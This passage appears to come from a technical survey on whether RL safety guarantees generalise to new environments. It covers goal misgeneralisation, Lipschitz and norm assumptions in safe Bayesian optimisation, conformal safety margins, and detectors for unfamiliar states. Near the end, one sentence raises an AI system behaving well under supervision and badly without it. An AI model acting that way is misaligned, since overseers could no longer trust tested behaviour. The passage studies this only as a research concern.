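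Other algorithms have done much worse even when the obstacles stayed where they were. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) tested agents on families of tasks in which the start, the goal or both move by a fixed distance from one task to the next. Agents trained on 5 tasks with a simulated car and were tested on 15 new ones, while those with simulated robot arms trained on 4 and were tested on 6 new ones.

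To score the agents, the researchers trained a neural network to act as a certificate, a function that gives each state and task a number. The number should meet four conditions:

- It is zero or more at safe states along a demonstration.
- It falls at every step until the agent reaches the goal.
- It falls again from one task to the next.
- It is negative at every unsafe state.

If a function meets these conditions exactly, every demonstration reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. The function's value keeps falling by a fixed amount but cannot go below zero, so the demonstration must eventually reach the goal. This theorem covers only the demonstrations. For a new task, Subramanian and colleagues count the states on the agent's path that violate the conditions and use that count as a score.

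Agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Most algorithms, including several designed to generalise, did badly on tasks with obstacles. In some runs, more than 90% of states were violations. The best of these algorithms did well when the obstacles were removed.

The link between violations and failure is partly built into the score, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. A car that crashes on the tenth of 100 steps has at least 90% violations regardless of its certificate. The experiments are still a useful warning that agents able to reach new goals may not reach them safely.

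Adding agents and obstacles can also make a method unsafe. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) compares methods trained with three agents and three or six obstacles, then tested with more of both on a map of the same size. The competing methods did not stay safe as the number of agents grew. The paper's own method, which builds the safety constraints into the controller, remained safe.

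### Learned goals

An agent can also act skilfully in a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent earns little of the intended reward but still acts capably, as if it were maximising some other reward.

The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun are an example. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so "move right" earned the same reward as "get the coin" and was apparently easier to learn.

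More training levels do not help if the coin is in the same place in all of them. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 such levels showed little sign of having learned to seek the coin. Varying the coin's position matters more. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins placed anywhere.

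Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so a designer who wanted it to reach lines would usually have got the wrong behaviour. Another agent earned rewards by opening chests, but keys had been scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward.

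*CoinRun* also describes an agent that did learn to collect the coin. After training on the usual levels, it continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information from them. This additionally required access to the new levels before the final test, and a robot may not have similar access to a new building before entering it.

### Searching for levels that separate two goals

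*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative training levels may not be enough. It separates levels where perfectly pursuing the wrong goal still gives the best possible score from "distinguishing" levels, where doing so can give a much worse score.

The delivery robot that mistook yellow tape for danger illustrates their first theorem. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training floors have an unmarked staircase. A robot that avoids tape instead of drops loses at most 1 on each of those floors, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce this robot. Now suppose 90% of the floors in the new buildings have unmarked stairs and the robot loses more than 0.8 on each. Its average there is more than 0.72 below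 the best. The theorem proves that this can happen, not that it usually does.

Their remedy is to train the agent on the levels where an adversary finds the highest regret, which here means the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. If the robot ignores unmarked stairs, the adversary supplies more levels that contain them.

This provably works under ideal conditions. A policy that does as well as possible on every level has no regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including whatever mixture it meets after training. This requires that the policy can observe which level it is on, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a weaker version without that requirement.

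The proof also assumes that the adversary can choose every level the agent could later meet, and that the reward is correct on all of them. For the robot, this means that someone must be able to build a training floor with unmarked stairs, and a fall there must count as harm. The method can find rare levels within the known range, but it cannot add escalators if nobody has included them.

The experiments used three mazes in which a mouse looked for cheese or opened chests. In two of the mazes, ordinary training on random levels went wrong unless about 10% of them were distinguishing levels. In the third, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so the percentage needed varies between environments.

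Training against an adversary usually needed fewer such levels. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, training against their most flexible adversary prevented the failure in all three mazes at every nonzero share of these levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. But regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside a small maze. When they estimated it instead, training against the same adversary did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests, because the best possible score was hard to estimate there.

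### Rewards nobody can observe

An agent may have to judge outcomes in places where it gets no feedback. A monitored Markov decision process models this situation as an environment that always produces a reward, which the agent observes only some of the time. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) studies a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot gains a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for overwatering.

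In the first test of generalisation, the robot could observe rewards only in the left half of a room. It trained a neural network to predict the missing rewards, and watered the plants in both halves about equally well. No agent could have known from the data that this was correct, because the data were equally consistent with a room in which watering plants on the right did harm. The network succeeded because plants that looked the same on both sides also needed the same care.

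Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half, where watering them carried a one-point penalty that the robot never observed. The cacti had a different code in the robot's input, but the robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. Nothing in its data showed that the difference mattered.

To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points and had it plan for the worst of them. For the most cautious policy, they repeatedly drew ten networks and improved the policy's score under the one that rated it lowest. This time the left half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the right half also had new kinds of plant.

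An ordinary policy watered one new kind of plant about four times per episode, while the most cautious policy watered it about 0.8 times on average. Both policies left two other new kinds alone. The cautious policy also watered ordinary plants more often than before, so it had not simply stopped working. But it would not have been cautious enough if watering the unfamiliar plant had caused irreversible harm.

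A model-based agent that learns which states are harmful has the same problem. For example, it might predict exactly where water will go but be wrong about whether watering a plant is harmful.

### When the premises fail

A safety theorem applies only where its premises hold, and it cannot be used to estimate the risk elsewhere. These failures do not refute any theorem, because the diabetes policies had no guarantee for unseen patients and the lava agents had none for unseen grids. Likewise, SCARED's success with obstacles near the edge does not extend its theorem to that case.

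Another premise can supply a figure. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a lemma that describes an environment by a list of numbers, called its context, and assumes that transitions and safety costs change smoothly with them. If the chance of harm was p₀ in the old context, then in the new one

P(harm) ≤ p₀ + Lδ

where δ is the distance between the two contexts and L is how sensitive safety is to the change. Suppose the only number is braking strength, which falls from 2 to 1.5 m/s², so δ is 0.5. With p₀ = 1% and L = 0.1, the chance of harm is at most 6%. With L = 2 the bound is 101%, which rules nothing out.

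In the diabetes study, the agent could not observe the traits that made patients different, so it could not calculate δ. The paper only sketches the lemma's proof. L also has to allow for errors that build up during a run. If each step's transition probabilities change by at most 0.001 per unit of context, a run of 100 steps needs an L of 0.1.

Sometimes no L is large enough. If a robot moving at 2 m/s can brake at 2 m/s², the barrier function lets it wait until it is one metre from the stairs before braking. If it always waits that long, any loss of braking strength will send it over the edge every time. A robot that starts braking at 1.5 metres can stop in time as long as it can still brake at 1.33 m/s² or more.

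The safety proof for brakes of 2 m/s² applies equally to both robots. Gradually weakening the brakes in an experiment would show which robot has a safety margin on floors the proof doesn't cover, but not how slippery the next floor will be.

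## Whether the assumptions behind the guarantees can be checked

An engineer can measure how slippery a floor is before a robot drives on it, but most assumptions behind a safety guarantee are harder to check because they cover every state in a region or every building the robot will enter. The approaches to unseen states rely on different assumptions, so choosing between them depends partly on which assumptions engineers can test before a failure.

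### A spike between two measurements

Methods that infer that nearby states are safe need an upper limit, L, on how fast the safety value g can change with distance. Suppose a robot measures the floor every 10 cm along a ten-metre corridor. As before, g is 1 on level floor and 0 at the tipping point. All 101 measurements are between 0.59 and 0.61, so g changes by at most 0.2 per metre between any two of them. The engineer doubles this figure to be careful and sets L to 0.4.

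A second corridor could be identical except for a crack 2 cm wide, halfway between two of the measured spots. In the crack, g falls from 0.6 to −0.4 within a centimetre, a slope of 100 per metre. The robot's measurements are the same in both corridors, so any formula that calculates L from them gives the same answer in both. The engineer's value, L = 0.4, is 250 times too small for the second corridor. With that value, a measurement of 0.6 certifies everything within 1.5 metres as safe, including the crack.

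Measuring every centimetre would find this crack but could still miss a narrower one. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large, even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

Measurements can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough. For example, readings of 0.6 and 0.5 taken 10 cm apart would rule out L = 0.4. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) likewise states that the data can give only a lower confidence bound on L unless an analyst has sampled every point.

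Estimates of the Lipschitz constant L improve with more data. The method in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) uses the smallest constant consistent with the measurements, which approaches the true one as the data grows without limit. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) offers a faster method that also converges. But a robot has to act after a finite number of measurements, and *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating L gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

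Knowing how the floor was built could show whether the robot's measurements are close enough together to find every crack. For example, if the builder can guarantee that no crack is narrower than 20 cm, measuring every 10 cm is enough. The robot then relies on the builder's guarantee as well as its own data.

### When the constants are wrong

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested how much harm wrong constants can do in SafeOpt, a popular algorithm that tunes a machine by trying one setting after another. A Gaussian process gives a confidence band for the performance of each setting, and the algorithm tries only settings that the band and the expansion rule certify as safe. The band's width depends on the factor β, whose theoretical value includes B, the designer's upper bound on the function's norm.

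As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every existing implementation had replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, usually a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee. To see how often a band with β = 2 fails, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. On average, the band missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. They took measurements from only a quarter of the range they checked, so many of the misses may have been in places without data.

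They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function of this kind, always with a valid L. With β fixed at 2, the algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With β computed from the theoretical formula using the correct norm, it never did. With the same formula but a norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs were unsafe, compared with the theorem's bound of about 100 if its premise had been true.

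If B is very large, the band can become so wide that the algorithm never leaves its starting settings. It is also hard to know what counts as large. Fiedler and colleagues review many mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that would let an engineer calculate an upper limit from realistic knowledge of a machine.

Their own algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), does not need B. It applies the expansion rule directly to each measurement y, after subtracting the largest possible measurement error, E. With y = 0.6, E = 0.05, L = 2 and a lowest acceptable value of 0, the rule certifies every setting within 0.275 of the measured one. If L and E are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting, whatever value of β it uses to explore. It explored well in experiments, although SafeOpt's proof about exploration does not cover it.

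LoSBO still needs a value for L. Fiedler and colleagues rule out estimating it from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This is a good reason to prefer L to B. For the distance to the nearest drop, for example, geometry alone gives L = 1. But a simulated floor gives the right L only if it includes the cracks. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also notes that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial in practice.

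The same review warns that safety also depends on the settings of the Gaussian process, and cites violations caused by wrong ones. One such setting is ℓ, the distance over which nearby values tend to be similar. In the earlier example, two measurements of 0.6 a metre apart were enough to certify the whole gap between them when ℓ was 1 m. With ℓ = 0.3 m, the lower edge of the band halfway across is −1.57, so the robot can't cross. The two measurements are consistent with either value of ℓ.

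### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the guess for B with an estimate, improving on the earlier algorithm *PACSBO* (2024). Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and sorts them by norm. It can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the largest remaining one as the estimate. We can be 99% confident that this estimate has at least a 90% chance of being high enough.

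In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting when it assumed 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. It also tuned a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm in 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the process that produced the true function. If hardly any of the random functions contain a narrow crack, the estimate will probably be too low for a floor that has one. They argue that guessing B also assumes something about the function, and that their method at least uses data to adjust the estimate. This is a fair reason to prefer their method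 to a guess, but it does not make the assumption easier to check.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm. They generate random functions that fit the data, then use the highest and lowest values at each setting as the confidence band. For 100 settings, their theorem requires about 2,300 functions to give 99% confidence that the band has at most a 10% chance of failing. The functions can include sudden jumps, which Gaussian processes handle badly. Tests on a real pendulum produced no safety violations. The guarantee depends on what they call a modelling assumption about the distribution of functions, so the designer has to anticipate sudden jumps to allow for them.

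*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) instead studies how an estimate of the norm grows with more data. The smoothest function that passes through a set of exact measurements never has a larger norm than the true function. Suppose the square of its norm is 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, as the spacing between measurements halves each time. The increases also halve, which suggests that the squared norm approaches 4 and that the true function's norm is therefore 2. The paper proves that the gap between the squared norm and its limit shrinks in a similarly regular way for many kernels, if the true function is smoother than the kernel requires.

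The method needs exact measurements and safe access to the whole region, and it does not cover the Gaussian kernel in the corridor example. It better suits functions that a computer can evaluate without moving a machine, such as a slow planning program that engineers want to replace with a faster approximation. Even then, a spike narrower than the finest spacing would leave the sequence 3, 3.5, 3.75 unchanged.

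### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Safety proofs based on a model need a limit on the model's error. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) states that the effect of data on the worst-case error cannot be estimated in general, and assumes that a constant, B, is known. An engineer who can accept a limit that holds most of the time can instead use conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a safety margin.

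1. The engineer records n stops that played no part in training the model.
2. For each stop, the engineer measures how far the robot overran the point where the model predicted it would stop.
3. The engineer sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate of α, the margin is the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 stops and α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that margin is 12 cm, the safety filter allows for the robot stopping up to 12 cm past the predicted point.

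The proof starts by adding the next stop's error to the list, which makes 100 errors. If every order of the 100 errors is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This works for any model, because a bad model gets a larger margin.

A very low miss rate requires a lot of data, with at least 9,999 recorded stops needed for a rate of one in 10,000. The miss rate is also an average over all stops, so if 4% of stops are on wet floors, the robot could overrun its margin on every one of them and still meet a 5% limit.

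Moments within a run are rarely exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore gives each run a single score and assumes that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution.

### When conditions change

Suppose all 99 recorded stops were on dry floors. On the wet floor described earlier, the robot needs two metres instead of one to stop from 2 m/s, so it overruns the predicted stopping distance by a metre, far more than the 12 cm margin. Nobody could have discovered this from the recordings.

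If the recordings include some stops on wet floors, the engineer can give the errors from those stops more weight. Suppose 2% of the recorded stops were on wet floors, where the robot always overran by about a metre. With α = 5%, the original margin can be too small to cover them. If 10% of stops in a hospital will be on wet floors, weighting the errors to match that share raises the margin to about a metre. This works only if the engineer knows the new share of wet-floor stops and the robot's braking on wet floors hasn't changed.

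Adaptive conformal prediction, mentioned earlier, adjusts the margin while the machine is running. A simple form of the rule is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η (eₜ − α)

Here qₜ is the margin at step t, η sets how quickly it changes, and eₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and η = 10 cm, each miss widens the margin by 9.5 cm and each success narrows it by 0.5 cm.

Adding up these changes over T steps gives

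(share of misses) − α = (qₜ₌ₜₑₙₙ − q₁) / (ηT)

where qₜ₌ₜₑₙₙ stands for the final margin. If the margin has changed by no more than a metre after 10,000 stops, the share of misses is within 0.1 percentage points of 5%. This is true however the conditions changed along the way.

The margin still adjusts only after misses have happened. If the robot moves to a wet floor with a margin of 12 cm and overruns by a metre every time, it misses ten times before the margin is wide enough. This can be acceptable when small errors are frequent and harmless, but in front of a staircase the first miss could destroy the robot.

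### Recognising an unfamiliar state

Asking for help or holding back works only if the agent notices that a state is unfamiliar. Plaut describes a test of this by Czempin and colleagues (2026) on CoinRun agents that had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. At each step the agent could ask for help, and if it did, a mentor played the rest of the level. The researchers compared the agents' scores with how often they asked. The baseline agent decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

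Two established detectors did no better than this baseline. One measures disagreement among several networks. The other, SVDD, learns a compact region that contains the training images, or a network's internal summaries of them, and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. A simpler rule worked better, in which the agent asks for help whenever its most probable action has a low probability.

Asking for help with the same small probability at every step also worked better than the baseline. With a probability of 1% per step, an agent that finishes a level in 40 steps has a 33% chance of asking, while one that has been stuck at the right-hand wall for 300 steps has a 95% chance. The rule works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so the agent can still ask afterwards. Plaut suggests repeating the test in a version where reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. That would show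 much more clearly whether a detector works in time to prevent harm.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Trinh, Danesh, Khanh and Plaut, found that none of the detectors, including those based on the agent's action probabilities, did better than asking for help at random at each step. The researchers found no correlation between SVDD's requests for help and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level. Plaut suspects that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than these detectors usually have to detect, and describes even the best results in the later study as moderate.

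Better training data can improve a detector. *INSIGHT* (2025) tests ways for a robot to detect when it should ask for help. A network turns camera images and instructions into the robot's actions. In conditions like those in training, a conformal threshold on the uncertainty of the network's output found 82% of the cases where the robot needed help, but only 32% of its requests were necessary. A detector trained on detailed labels of when help was needed found 78% of the cases, and 80% of its requests were necessary. Conformal prediction only sets a threshold on a signal, so it cannot make a weak signal more informative. Training on labels can, but people can label only the kinds of trouble they have already seen.

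### Uncertainty in a learned world model

A learned model can make a confident prediction about a state that is missing from its data. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car whose world model was trained without recordings of the car entering one dangerous area. When the model predicted a path into that area, it showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would allow the car to drive in.

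Their method, UNISafe, adds a measure of uncertainty to the kind of filter that Nakamura and colleagues used on bags of Skittles. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the method measures how much they disagree by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual predictions from the uncertainty of the combined prediction. If every network gives a block a 50% chance of slipping, they agree and the result is zero. If half predict that it will certainly slip and half that it certainly won't, the result is high.

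The filter then treats high disagreement as a form of harm. It replaces the original safety score ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ (ε − u) }

where u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The score is negative if the model predicts a known kind of harm or if u is above ε. Because the filter looks ahead, it can steer away before the robot reaches the unfamiliar state.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, using recordings from the same source as the training data. This limits how often the method flags familiar runs as unfamiliar, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet that limit. The calibration doesn't guarantee that the method will flag unfamiliar states, because there are no examples of those to calibrate with.

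The experiments are therefore the main evidence that the filter works. In one test, the simulated car never entered the dangerous area in any of the 1,000 training recordings, yet the filter still recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. This result depends heavily on the threshold, since raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling. It failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with UNISafe. A version that did not separate disagreement from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, in 18% of trials, but left the task unfinished in 28%, compared with 8% for UNISafe. On a real robot playing Jenga, UNISafe prevented more tower collapses than the earlier filter when the researchers replayed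 50 recorded failures.

These results show that accounting for uncertainty can make a learned filter safer, but that one failure in five can remain. Seo and colleagues note that the method assumes a familiar, safe starting state and no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. The model can also be wrong in states that count as familiar. The networks that measure disagreement are separate from the world model, so they may not reflect its uncertainty.

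### Whether detectors measure the right similarity

Plaut leaves open whether standard detectors in effect measure the kind of similarity on which his theorems about asking for help rely.

A detector that compares camera images could easily measure differences that don't matter for safety and miss ones that do. Repainting a wall changes much of the image without affecting the robot's stopping distance, while a thin film of water changes the stopping distance but may hardly show. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only a small part of the image, but it changes where the agent needs to go.

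One way to test a detector would be to collect pairs of states in a simulator and check whether the robot causes harm when it copies the mentor's action from one state to the other. If copying often causes harm when the detector rates the two states as similar, the detector is measuring the wrong thing. A good result on thousands of pairs would be encouraging, but there could still be a dangerous state between the ones tested.

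Plaut also wants agents to learn from close calls, which are actions that did no irreparable harm but were clearly dangerous in hindsight. For example, an agent driving a car could learn about collisions from passing within inches of another car. But he points out that smoothness assumptions are hard to apply to two similar situations when only one of them involves irreparable harm.

Suppose a robot stops 2 cm before the edge of a staircase, and would have fallen if it had stopped 4 cm further. If its chance of avoiding catastrophe drops from 1 to 0 over those 4 cm, L must be at least 25 per metre. With such a large L, a mentor's advice is no use even 4 cm away from where the mentor gave it.

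The distance left after stopping is more informative, because it changes gradually. If three stops leave 40 cm, then 15 cm, then 2 cm, the robot can detect that it is getting closer to disaster. But the designer has to know in advance that this distance matters. According to Plaut, how to model close calls in general is an open question.

### Testing the source of environments

A certificate based on a random sample of floors requires neither L nor a detector, but it may stop holding when the list of customers' buildings changes.

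More tests on data from the original source won't reveal such a change. Plaut cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from a single hospital. The networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on X-rays from the first hospital that they hadn't been trained on.

An engineer can often detect a change in visible features without putting the robot at risk. Suppose 3% of the original floors were wet, and a person with a camera finds that 12 of the first 100 new floors are wet. If the source had not changed, the chance of finding at least 12 would be less than one in 10,000. The engineer could also train a classifier to distinguish photographs of old and new floors. If it succeeds on photographs it wasn't trained on, the two sources differ, though the difference may be as minor as carpet colour.

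Rare features are much harder to rule out. If the first 100 new floors have no escalators, up to 3% of all new floors could still have one by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 floors without an escalator. Photographs also can't show some things that affect safety, such as how well the brakes work on a new kind of flooring.

Checking outcomes accounts for such hidden differences, but only after the robot has run. Suppose a guarantee limits the failure rate to 1%, and the robot falls on nine of the first 300 new floors. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of nine or more falls would be about 0.4%, so the guarantee has very probably stopped holding, but the engineer learns this only after nine accidents. Counting near misses could give an earlier warning, though estimating the risk of a fall from them requires a further assumption.

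Some conditions are hard to include in any test. Plaut points out that an AI system might behave well under human supervision and badly without it. For such a system, the end of supervision is a change of conditions, so good behaviour in supervised tests is weak evidence of how it will behave unsupervised.

### The premises compared

The table includes the premises behind proofs from a given world model and behind advice from a mentor, because these premises also have to hold in states the agent has not visited.

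| Premise | What it buys | Can anyone check it beforehand? | What happens when it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety changes by at most L per unit of distance | Each measurement certifies the states around it | Data can refute L but not confirm it; physics or design knowledge can support it | The agent may enter a harmful state that it has certified as safe |
| The function's norm is at most B | A confidence band over a whole region | Not from data alone; estimates need further assumptions | The band is too narrow somewhere, and the agent may try unsafe actions |
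| The world model allows for everything the real system can do | A proof for every state in a region | In part, by testing the machine and inspecting the site | The proof is valid for the model, but the real machine can still cause harm |
| Future errors resemble past ones | A safety margin with a stated average miss rate | Only for conditions that engineers can record or reproduce | Misses become more frequent, and an adaptive margin widens only after they occur |
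| The agent recognises unfamiliar states | It can ask for help or hold back in time | Only on the kinds of unfamiliar state that testers include | The agent acts as if the state were familiar |
| A mentor's action is nearly as good in similar states | The agent can reuse old advice | In part, by comparing the mentor's advice in sampled pairs of states | The agent copies an action that is dangerous in the new state |
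| New environments come from the same source as the sample | A limit on the average failure rate | Yes for a fixed list of environments sampled at random; no for later changes to the list | The limit no longer applies, and outcomes may reveal this only through accidents |
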